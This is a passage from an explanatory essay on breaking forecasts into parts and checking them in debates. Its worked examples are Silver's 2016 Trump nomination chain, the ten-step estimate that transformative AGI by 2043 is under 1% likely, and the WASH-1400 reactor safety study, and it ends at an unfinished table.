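| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the question improved estimates for five of the six large numbers, though the gains on shoes and trousers could easily be chance. It made estimates worse for three of the four small numbers. That second result depends heavily on the question about Argentine immigrants, the only one of the three where the harm was statistically clear on its own. People had to start from the population of the United States, and their median guess at it was wrong by a factor of almost two. MacGregor and Armstrong add that the parts of this problem were no easier to estimate than the answer, and that the errors weren't independent.

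Splitting a question also made people a little less overconfident, though their answers fell within 10% of the truth no more often. Those who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, and 10.9% were. Those who answered in parts expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were.

We shouldn't expect the largest gains to carry over to a forecast like the fusion one. People can be wrong about the number of car accidents by a factor of 93 because that number has no upper limit. A probability can't exceed 100%, so someone who gives a 30% event a probability of 90% is wrong by a factor of three and couldn't overestimate it by much more. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that splitting may help with very small numbers as it does with very large ones, and give the example of the one-in-100-million yearly chance of dying of botulism. If so, splitting would help more with rare disasters than with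 questions where the answer lies between 10% and 90%.

### Experiments with probabilities

People have trouble judging the probability of a chain of events all at once. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people for the probability that three independent events would all happen. The answer cannot exceed the probability of the least likely event, but fewer than half of the respondents consistently kept to that limit. As a group, they greatly overestimated the answer. Multiplying the individual probabilities avoids this particular mistake.

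Breaking up a question can't remove errors in the parts. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) worked out how such errors combine in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*. In a measurement model of the kind they use, a stated probability is a person's settled opinion plus some random error, so the same person may say 40% on Monday and 45% on Friday. With such a model, one can compare the random error in a direct answer with the error in an answer assembled from parts.

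The rail line from the earlier example shows how this works. The debater there gave an 80% chance that parliament votes the money, a 45% chance that the line opens if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't:

P(opens) = 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.40

Write *v* for the chance of the vote, *a* and *b* for the chances that the line opens with and without it, and σ for the typical random error in any one stated probability. If the errors are small and independent, the typical error in the combined answer is about

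σ × √(v² + (1 − v)² + (a − b)²)

For the rail line this is 0.86σ, which is 14% less than the error σ of a direct forecast. If the vote were a toss-up, the error would fall to 0.75σ, because the two conditional estimates would count equally and their errors would average out best. But if the vote were a toss-up and also nearly decided whether the line opens, with a 95% chance of opening after a "yes" and 5% after a "no", the error would rise to 1.14σ. Almost all of any error about the vote would then carry over into the forecast.

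A chain benefits less because it multiplies estimates instead of averaging them. The three steps on the state's route to the rail line (0.8, 0.9 and 0.5) give an error of 0.94σ. Ten steps of 0.9 give an error of 1.22σ on a forecast of only 0.35. The model covers only random error. If the debater is 10 percentage points too hopeful about the line both with and without the vote, the combined forecast is also 10 points too high.

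Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested this kind of averaging in two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general-knowledge questions. The students estimated some probabilities directly, while others were calculated from their estimates of conditional probabilities tied to a related event. They answered the questionnaire more than once, which showed how much their answers varied. The calculated probabilities were more consistent and more accurate than the direct estimates. The researchers attribute this to the averaging of random errors and a reduced tendency to give overly extreme answers.

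This is the most encouraging result for forecasters who work in probabilities, but it comes from general-knowledge questions and a single related event, so it may not hold for forecasts of the future or chains of ten events. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had seldom compared forecasts split into parts with a control group's forecasts of the whole. Most of the exceptions they list concern time series, such as estimating a trend and a seasonal pattern separately. They also warn that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when making so many judgements tires people out. The article estimates that four forecasters could run a first test on yes-or-no questions in under six hours, by making a total of 70 forecasts of 20 minutes each, with and without multiplication.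 No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have filled this gap for human forecasters.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Long-range forecasts from the past are a poor source of evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast seems close, but it included no probability or range, so nobody can say whether a miss of a quarter of a billion people should count against it.

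Tetlock's earlier project on expert political judgement collected probabilities for events one to five years ahead. Accuracy fell as the forecasts extended further into the future, at a rate that depended on the region and the kind of event, and experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates. Tetlock had also asked a few people, almost as an afterthought, about events up to 25 years away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored those answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last of them fell due in 2022.

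Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years, and the 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted four people in the first group and 11 in the second as experts on nuclear proliferation. Across all three horizons, these experts averaged a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, against 0.057 for everyone else. At ten and 25 years, they easily beat a rule that always gave the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On the border questions, experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain.

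*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by the same researchers, measures the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. On nuclear proliferation, the figure fell from 0.98 for five-year questions to 0.97 for 25-year questions among experts, and from 0.93 to 0.89 among non-experts. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The paper adopts commentator Daniel Treisman's explanation that proliferation has more regular causes. A state needs the means to build a bomb and leaders who want one, while borders move for various local reasons.

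So accuracy needn't collapse over 25 years, at least on some subjects. But the study is small, and the researchers chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance. The probability scale went up in steps of 0.1, and 65% of answers were zero. Only three of the countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Experts put the chance of this happening over 25 years at between 71% and 75% for each of them, and non-experts put it at just over 50%. Experts also gave a 52% chance to Iran, which did not become a declared nuclear power.

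The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and nobody asked them to break the questions down. The best evidence that people can forecast 25 years ahead therefore comes from overall judgements, with no separate claims for a judge to check.

One thing a judge could have checked in 1997 was whether a person's forecasts for different horizons fitted together. If an event has the same chance *f* in every period and the periods are independent, its chance over *T* periods is

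1 − (1 − f)^T

The 1997 group also gave probabilities for the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts put it at 5% on average over ten years and 40% over 100 years, which is consistent because 5% per decade compounds to 40% over ten decades. The non-experts said 13% and 42%, but 13% per decade compounds to 75%. This mismatch doesn't by itself prove an error, since they might have expected the danger to fade after the first decade, and group averages don't have to compound exactly. An opponent would do well to ask about it, but the judge couldn't learn from the answer whether 5% or 13% was nearer the truth.

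### When the forecaster gains and the judge doesn't

All these experiments measure whether splitting a question improves the estimate of the person who splits it, but a debate judge needs to know whether somebody else's estimate is sound. Someone who estimates film sales in six steps may come much closer to the truth because the errors in the six guesses partly cancel. The judge can look up the population and the average family size, but still can't check the other four guesses.

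Lawrence and colleagues noticed that some advocates of splitting questions had no evidence that it improves accuracy and defended it because it leaves an audit trail. A judge can follow the whole trail and still arrive at a bad forecast.

The students in these experiments also had no reason to prefer a high answer to a low one, and the researchers wrote nearly all the splits. A debater chooses the parts and wants to win, so there is less reason to expect the errors to cancel. Even without that motive, people may estimate less accurately when they write their own splits. In an experiment by Armstrong and his co-authors, 11 students who split two problems themselves did worse on both than 11 who received ready-made splits, though the difference could be due to chance. A debate could copy the experiments by having a third party write the split before either side gives a number.

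Splitting can still help a judge to catch a gross error. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that the 1975 article originally gave the number of postcards in the radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Its authors missed the misprint in proof, and other papers repeated the number without question. Dividing the total by the number of pupils would have exposed the error. If the Philadelphia area had 300,000 high-school pupils, 66.5 billion cards would mean more than 220,000 handwritten cards each, while 66.5 million would mean about 220. But if the true figure had been overstated by only 10%, the division would have given about 244 cards each, and no reader could have told from this that the total was wrong.

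## Multiplying stages: Trump's 2016 nomination and AGI by 2043

In August 2015, Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. He got this figure by multiplying Trump's chances of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. Eight years later, two researchers multiplied ten probabilities to argue that AI has less than a 1% chance of doing nearly all human work cheaply by 2043.

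Both forecasts show every step and number, as a debate requires. Critics of both complained that a long enough chain of steps can make anything look unlikely.

### Six stages at 50% each

*Multiple stage fallacy*, on the online encyclopedia Arbital, lists Silver's six stages. Trump had to get through the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Silver's explanation that the 2% came from giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying six halves gives 1/64, or 1.6%.

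Silver relied on the "The Party Decides" theory, which holds that a party wants a nominee who will carry out its agenda and can win in November. He found it hard to think of a candidate who did worse than Trump on both counts. Trump was exceptionally unpopular with independent voters and had once supported abortion rights and universal health care. A judge could have checked those facts, but they don't justify giving each of the six stages a probability of exactly 50%.

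By mid-March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. The chain implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reports that prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 74%.

Trump's victory is evidence against Silver's 2% forecast but doesn't prove it wrong, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50. A 20% forecast would have given the result ten times the probability that Silver did, so the result shifts the odds between the two forecasts by a factor of ten in favor of the 20% forecast. But it doesn't show which stage Silver misjudged. He eventually wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

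The gap between 25% and 74% is more informative because it concerns only the last two stages. The markets could have been wrong too. In a FiveThirtyEight survey that spring, quoted by Political Wire, delegate experts expected Trump to finish the primaries slightly short of the 1,237 delegates he needed, so giving the fifth stage about 50% was defensible. But FiveThirtyEight added that he might come close enough to clinch the nomination in the six weeks before the convention, which made halving his chances again for the endgame much harder to defend.

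### Three ways to get a number that is too low

Yudkowsky used Silver's article to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. He traced the problem to three errors.

One is failing to update on earlier successes. A world where all the earlier stages have gone well may differ a lot from the one the forecaster expects. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a candidate is a passing fad, who survives each stage with probability 0.45, and a 10% chance that he is a strong contender, who survives each with probability 0.95. His chance of surviving the first stage is

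0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.50

Fads tend to drop out along the way, so a candidate who is still in the race is more likely to be a strong one. The correct probabilities for the six stages therefore rise:

0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.79, 0.86

They multiply to 8%, about five times Silver's figure. Once the candidate has passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 68% instead of 25%. So a forecaster could reasonably have given Trump a low chance in August and a high one in March. Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting probability might not have been crazy. He objects to the claim that Trump would still have had only a 50% chance at each of the last two stages after winning the first four. He adds that even people who know the rule tend to update too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than living through it.

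Another error is avoiding probabilities near 1. Suppose ten steps each have a true probability of 0.99, so that the outcome has a 90% chance. A forecaster who is uneasy going above 0.90, and so gives each step 0.90, will get 35%. The arithmetic is the same as for shading, but the forecaster need not intend to mislead. Adding stages makes the error worse. If a step has a true probability of 0.90 and someone divides it into three, the parts should average about 0.97. A cautious forecaster who gives each part 0.90 will get 0.73 for the whole step.

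Yudkowsky thinks this error is especially tempting for people who have read about overconfidence. To match the markets in March 2016, a forecaster had to give something like 90% for the delegate stage and 80% for the convention stage, and both numbers would have sounded rash. He also warns that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

The remaining error is ignoring other routes to the outcome. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning a majority of delegates, after which he is 98% likely to be the nominee. If he falls short, he still has a 35% chance of winning at a contested convention. His overall chance is

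0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.73

A forecaster who assumes that Trump must win a majority and then also survive a convention fight, with a 50% chance of surviving it, gets only 0.30. Yudkowsky didn't think this error mattered much in Silver's case. Arbital later used Silver's sixth stage as an example of the error, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight.

### In defence of multiplying

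If the stages are all necessary and the probabilities are conditional, their product is the probability of the outcome, however small it looks. Yudkowsky's advice never to use this style of reasoning therefore goes too far. Some readers of his post objected that the word "fallacy" encourages people to dismiss an estimate because it has many stages, without finding anything wrong with it. In a debate, an opponent who alleges this fallacy should have to name the step whose probability is too low, or the route that is missing, and offer a better number.

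Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people when they die, in the hope that later technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered each charge. His probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For instance, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed first. He had also considered what success at the early steps would imply for the later ones. If anyone ever became able to simulate him, computers would probably be very cheap by then, so he gave little weight to the risk that running the simulation would cost too much.

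He saw only one main route to revival, scanning the frozen brain and simulating it. He put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect it during freezing are too toxic. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

He conceded that it is hard to imagine a run of surprising successes and absorb what they would mean, and he took this as a reason to trust such forecasts less. He also conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" failures that together they added up to a 75% chance of failure, an error he later corrected.

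One reader of Yudkowsky's post illustrated the objection about updating with Kaufman's numbers, which gave roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and successful, in which case most of the later risks would be smaller too. Kaufman would have had to account for effects like this in about 30 probabilities.

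Kaufman's best argument comes from business. Companies routinely estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, choosing a product and paying for it, by multiplying the rates for each step. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a website may have thousands of past visitors at every step, and the rate at the payment page is measured only among people who got that far, so it is already conditional on the earlier steps. Silver had no comparable data for a candidate who had survived four stages against the party's wishes.

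Another commenter, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied stages all the time. This is only one person's recollection, but it fits what Tetlock and Gardner wrote about superforecasters splitting questions. Kaufman pointed out that Yudkowsky had named only two failures of the method, and that settling whether it usually helps or hurts would take many more examples.

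Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also make a forecast too high. Suppose an event could happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 1%. The total is 10%, but someone who gives each one 5% because they hesitate to go lower gets 50%. So a debater has a reason to present a chain of requirements when arguing for a low number and a list of routes when arguing for a high one.

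A judge can catch some of this by asking for the probability of the whole claim as well as of its parts. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts the chance of going to war at 50%, the chance of war with Russia at 50%, and the chance of war with China at 50%. Unless the two wars would always happen together, the first number is too low or the others are too high. The judge can see this conflict without knowing anything about foreign policy, but can't tell from it which number to change.

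### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, acknowledged that their method risked the multiple-stage fallacy and explained why they thought they had avoided it. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined transformative AGI as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took the cost limit to mean under $25 an hour. An AI that surpassed people at everything but cost more would not count, nor would a cheap one that excelled at some jobs but could not do others.

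The table below lists their ten conditions. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The last column sorts the conditions by the evidence a judge could have checked in 2023.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Evidence available in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 0.60 | Mostly judgement |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 0.40 | Mostly judgement, with self-driving cars as a comparison |
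| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 0.16 | Present facts about chip prices, plus an estimate of the computing needed |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 0.60 | Present facts about existing robots, plus judgement |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 0.46 | Present facts about chip output |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 0.70 | Mostly judgement |
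| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 0.90 | Mostly judgement |
| Wars don't derail progress | 0.70 | Past wars, plus judgement about Taiwan |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 0.90 | Base rate |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 0.95 | Base rate |
| All ten | 0.004 | Arithmetic |

All ten steps are conditional, so present facts and base rates are only evidence for their probabilities. For example, a judge could have looked up the price of the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, or the output of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chips. To work out a cost per hour, the judge would also have needed to know how much computing a human-level AI worker requires, and experts disagreed about that by factors of thousands.

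The estimate for depressions is the clearest use of a base rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a depression at about 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over 20 years. They assumed that many depressions would not delay AGI past 2043, which left a 5% risk.

They admitted that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds" and invited readers to put in their own numbers. The ten probabilities would need a geometric mean of about 0.79 to reach 10%, and about 0.93 to reach 50%. The geometric mean of their own estimates is 0.58. They warned that readers would find it hard to get above 10%. Yudkowsky would reply that people who avoid numbers near 1 should be expected to have this difficulty whether or not AGI is likely.

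They also defended themselves against the other two errors. They kept the steps general so that the chain wouldn't depend on one design for AGI. They said they had also conditioned properly. They expected a world on track for AGI to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does, and their probability for that step would otherwise have been much lower than 46%. They also thought such a world would face more risk from war, regulation and engineered pandemics.

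### What critics said about dependence

Some critics thought the estimates still weren't conditioned enough on the earlier steps. One noticed that the depression step used an ordinary-looking rate of 0.5% a year, even though the earlier steps assume cheap AI and cheap robots that can do almost any job, and such a world might be booming. Sanders agreed that it would look wildly different, but replied that most of the years before 2043 would come before AGI arrived, and that AGI couldn't be counted on to build the chips needed to train the first AGI. This is a good answer for the early years but a weaker one for the last few, when AI would already be automating much of the economy.

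Another critic argued that doing well on one condition can make up for doing badly on another, so several of the conditions are not separate hurdles. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can manage with a clumsier robot. Suppose that five independent factors each have an even chance of helping or hurting, and that only their total matters. The chance that the total is above average is 1/2, but the chance that all five factors help is 1/32.

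Sanders answered that they had avoided that mistake by using conditional probabilities. But if success requires only a good enough total, requiring five separate successes leaves out every case in which one factor compensates for another, even with conditional probabilities. Sanders had a better reply on chips, where their estimate averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs. That allows for some of the trade-off, though critics could still dispute the range.

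The list is also lopsided, because five of its ten conditions cover events that might derail progress and none covers events that might speed it up. One critic estimated a roughly 20% chance that a war over Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could have allowed for such effects in the earlier steps, but an effect without its own row is easier to forget.

Sanders thought the main crux, the question whose answer would most narrow the disagreement, was how fast AI would improve itself. If AI systems speed up AI research, meeting the first condition makes the next four more likely, and the probabilities should climb as they did for the imaginary candidate. His critic thought automated research would radically shorten the time to AGI. Sanders expected a smaller effect. He said that automating half the work at a laboratory with 400 employees would be like having 800,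 and that the researchers would still have to wait for computing power.

### The forecast after three and a half years

By December 2026, about three and a half of the forecast's 20 years had passed, but the passage of time alone changes the forecast little. If the risks from war, pandemics and depressions are spread evenly over the period, and a judge finds that none of them has derailed progress so far, the chance of avoiding all three for the remaining time rises from 60% to 65%, and the whole forecast rises from 0.40% to 0.44%.

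The evidence on algorithms could matter more. The forecasting skill that Alexander reported is one valuable ability, and the first condition requires nearly all of them. But suppose progress since 2023 led a judge to raise the first condition to 0.95 and the second, on learning speed, to 0.90. The forecast would still be only 1.4% if the third condition, on cost, stayed at 0.16. Raising that to 0.80 as well would bring the forecast to 7%. A judge who raised only the first two would repeat the mistake of failing to update on earlier successes, because better algorithms usually also make a given task cheaper to run.

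Chips allow a more exact check. The essay's hypothetical future chip is 100 times as cost-effective as the H100. One critic replied that two more decades of existing trends would achieve most of that gain. A hundredfold gain over 20 years means growth of about 26% a year, or a doubling about every three years. At that pace, the best chips of late 2026 should offer a little over twice as much computing per dollar as the H100 did in 2023. A judge could check this against price lists and published test results. The result would be evidence about the cost of computing, but not about how much computing a human-level AI worker would need.

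### What an opponent could have shown at the time

An opponent of Silver's forecast in August 2015 could have started with the polls. Trump had already taken first place in national polls of Republicans, according to Cook Political Report's *Trump Conundrum*, although few if any experienced party professionals or political reporters thought he could win. The polls were easy to check, but citing them would have started a dispute over reference classes. Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* explains that the polls were starting to favour Trump, while party support and fund-raising, the traditional signs of a strong candidate, favoured somebody else. Even Princeton Election Consortium, which criticised the six-stage theory, doesn't claim that the answer was obvious that summer. Its *Did data journalism lose* places the moment when one could recognise Trump as a serious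 contender somewhere between July 2015 and January 2016.

The party's rules would have made a better leaf claim, because they connect one stage to the next. After its long contest in 2012, the Republican Party designed its calendar and delegate rules to let a front-runner finish quickly, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *GOP Delegate Rules Are Helping Trump* (2016). Princeton Election Consortium's *The GOP's deadline problem* later simulated the effect and found that, in a field of four, a candidate averaging 30% of the vote could take half the delegates through Super Tuesday, when 11 states voted in March. Trump had won 24% in Iowa and 35% in New Hampshire. So if he survived the early votes and his rivals stayed in the race, the delegate stage would become easier for him. An opponent who knew the rules' purpose could have made this general point in 2015, before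 anyone had voted.

The opponent could also have asked what passing the fifth stage meant. If it meant winning 1,237 delegates, which is enough for the nomination, the sixth stage's probability should have been far above 50%. Correcting that mistake by raising it to 95% would have moved the forecast from 1.6% to 3.0%, so the judge would still have thought that Trump was very likely to lose.

In 2023, the claims that were easiest to check had even less effect on the forecast. If an opponent had persuaded the judge that pandemics and depressions posed no threat to AGI, the forecast would have risen from 0.40% to 0.47%.

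The cost step was a better target. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it partly on an estimate that matching one firing of a synapse, the junction between two brain cells, takes about a million computer operations. A critic pointed out that such figures implied that matching human vision would take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used. Yet computers already equalled people on a range of measurable visual tasks. A judge could have confirmed this from published results. Sanders said he and Allyn-Feuer did not think AI had to simulate neurons precisely, but that he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate somewhat. He thought cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the cost step's probability. That would have raised the forecast to between 0.65% and 0.9%, still below 1%.

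To raise the probability much further, the opponent would have had to challenge the structure of the chain. It could have asked for a single probability that algorithms, chip prices and chip production would together be good enough, instead of a separate target for each. No record contains that number either, but the judge could have checked the reason for combining them with simple arithmetic, since an AGI that needs a tenth of the computing also needs a tenth of the chips. Sanders could have replied that the 46% for production already allowed for this, and the judge would then have had to examine the range of computing needs behind that figure.

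## Reactor accident estimates built from component failure rates

By 1975, power companies had run large water-cooled reactors for a total of about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without melting a core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, that year, after about 60 people had worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way.

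The record of 200 reactor-years without a meltdown was too short to support an estimate that low. If cores melt at a constant rate *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time is about e^(−200r). That chance falls to 5% when *r* is 0.015, so the record was strong evidence only against rates above about one in 67. The study's estimate was 300 times lower, so the evidence for it had to come from component failure rates.

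*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the American Nuclear Society, describes a 1957 report on an accident that could kill 3,400 people. A poll of experts put its probability at around one in a million per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team later estimated about one in a billion for an accident of similar size, with 3,300 early deaths. Splitting the question into parts lowered the estimate by a factor of about 1,000, but the accident record was, and still is, too short to determine which figure was closer.

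### From a failed shutdown to a melted core

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the causes. If water can flow through either of two valves, both must close to stop the flow, so the probability of losing the flow is the product of the probabilities that each valve closes, provided the failures are independent. The fault trees used failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves, and error rates for operators and maintenance crews. The parts had failed often enough, in reactors or elsewhere, to leave records. Adding the probabilities of all the separate paths that end in a meltdown gives the overall estimate.

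One such path begins when something disturbs a boiling-water reactor, such as the loss of power from the grid, and the control rods fail to shut it down. The figures come from a later review of the study by Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. NRC staff knew of one shutdown system that had turned out not to work, during a test in Germany, in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. A reactor has about six significant disturbances a year, and an automatic switch that turns off certain pumps cuts the risk of a melt by a factor of ten. Suppose, pessimistically, that every failed shutdown would melt the core without that switch. Then:

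- chance that a shutdown fails when needed: 1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006
- failed shutdowns per reactor-year: 6 × 0.00006 ≈ 0.00035
- melts per reactor-year: 0.00035 × 0.1 = 0.000035, or about one in 29,000

Rasmussen's team had used a failure rate for the shutdown system four to five times lower, which would make the chance of this path about one in 130,000. Many reactors didn't have the pump switch in 1975. Without it, the same calculation gives one in 2,900, well above the study's total for all paths. The team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others.

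A judge could confirm every input except the pessimistic assumption and still know little about the result, because the whole calculation depends on a single failure in Germany. When a rare event has happened once, the usual 95% interval for its true rate runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times it. That is already wider than the study's factor-of-five uncertainty for its final answer.

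### The Lewis review

The NRC set up the review in 1977, after a long controversy, under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its members included former critics and defenders of the study. They concluded that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more widely. It had given discussions of reactor safety a logical framework and information about which accidents were more likely. It had also revealed a check valve problem that nobody had been looking for, which was the largest contributor to the risk of a melt in one type of reactor. The affected plants had dealt with the problem by 1978.

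Lewis and colleagues had much less confidence in the number, and couldn't tell whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low. The team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the estimate, but had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which probably lowered it. The reviewers were certain that an error range of a factor of five was too small. Some of the failure rates came from only a few data points, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the team hadn't carried all the uncertainties through to the final figure. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right even though nobody could measure whether they were.

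The reviewers also called the report inscrutable. They could seldom trace a calculation from beginning to end, or tell which figures were measurements and which were opinions. They didn't object to opinions as such, since experienced people can judge odds well, as bookmakers do with horses. But a debate judge can't use a decomposition that nobody can trace, even if its parts are good.

The NRC (1979) supported wider use of such assessments. But it no longer regarded the study's overall estimate of accident risk as reliable, according to WISE International, a campaign group that quotes the NRC's statement.

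*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a reanalysis by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, though others thought it might be too low. The reanalysis agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

### Two pumps that fail together

A common-cause failure is one in which a single event disables several parts that the analyst has treated as independent. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flooded room or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Write *p* for the chance that one pump fails and *β* for the shared fraction:

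P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.00005

That is about one in 20,000, or 51 times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so adding a third pump with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

The judge could check each pump's failure rate and the multiplication, and find both correct. The mistake is assuming that the second pump's failure rate stays at 0.1% after the first has failed. It rises to about 5%. The judge could detect this from pump records only if they covered both pumps together, and even then would expect just one double failure in 20,000 joint tests.

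Rasmussen's team knew about the problem but had no good way to quantify it. If three neighbouring control rods each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. The team also considered a model in which, when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time, which raises the chance to one in a million. It then used the geometric mean of the two figures, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind", because the lower figure was absurd and nothing justified placing the answer midway. An ordinary average of the two would have been 500 times higher.

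*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. The core survived, and Lewis and colleagues cited the fire as an example of how well people can adapt during an accident. In a debate, the opponent could have made a leaf claim that the cables for all five systems passed through the same space. The judge could have checked that claim against the plant's drawings, without estimating any probability.

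### Meltdowns since the study

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American plants had run for perhaps 500 reactor-years by then. At a rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 2.5%. At one in 4,000, the top of the study's range, it was about 12%.

Ending the count just after an accident makes the record look worse than it is. Roughly 100 American reactors have run for most of the time since, with no further core melt. The full record is about one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, compared with the 0.2 melts expected from the study's estimate. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 18%, which is not low enough to refute it.

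The worldwide count depends on whether core melts with a shared cause count as separate events. In 2011, three reactor cores melted at Fukushima in Japan after a tsunami cut off the plant's power. If water-cooled reactors have run for about 15,000 reactor-years, the study's rate implies 0.75 expected melts. The probability of four or more independent melts would then be below 1%. But the Fukushima melts were a common-cause failure. If they count as one accident, the total is two, and the probability of two or more separate accidents is about 17%.

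These comparisons are rough. They leave out Chernobyl, whose reactor had a very different design. Rasmussen's team studied American plants of the 1970s and warned against applying their rate to later plants, which they expected to be safer. The team also assumed that a molten core would eventually break out of its containment building, but at Three Mile Island the fuel only partly melted and stayed inside the reactor vessel. Still, the record fits a rate near the top of the study's range better than a rate one-twelfth of the study's average.

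The accident improved the study's reputation more than it supported the study's numerical estimate. It began with a routine disturbance. A valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread what was happening. The study had identified disturbances, small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the accident rescued the study. The study was a better guide to which accidents to worry about than to how much to worry.

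### What people miss when a branch is missing

Rasmussen's team admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but thought they were unlikely to have missed an important one. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice such gaps in a 1978 experiment about cars that won't start. They showed one group of students a fault tree with six main causes, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

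People who noticed that causes were missing should have moved those causes' share into "all other problems". The table's last column gives the share that branch should have had, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group and tree | People | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
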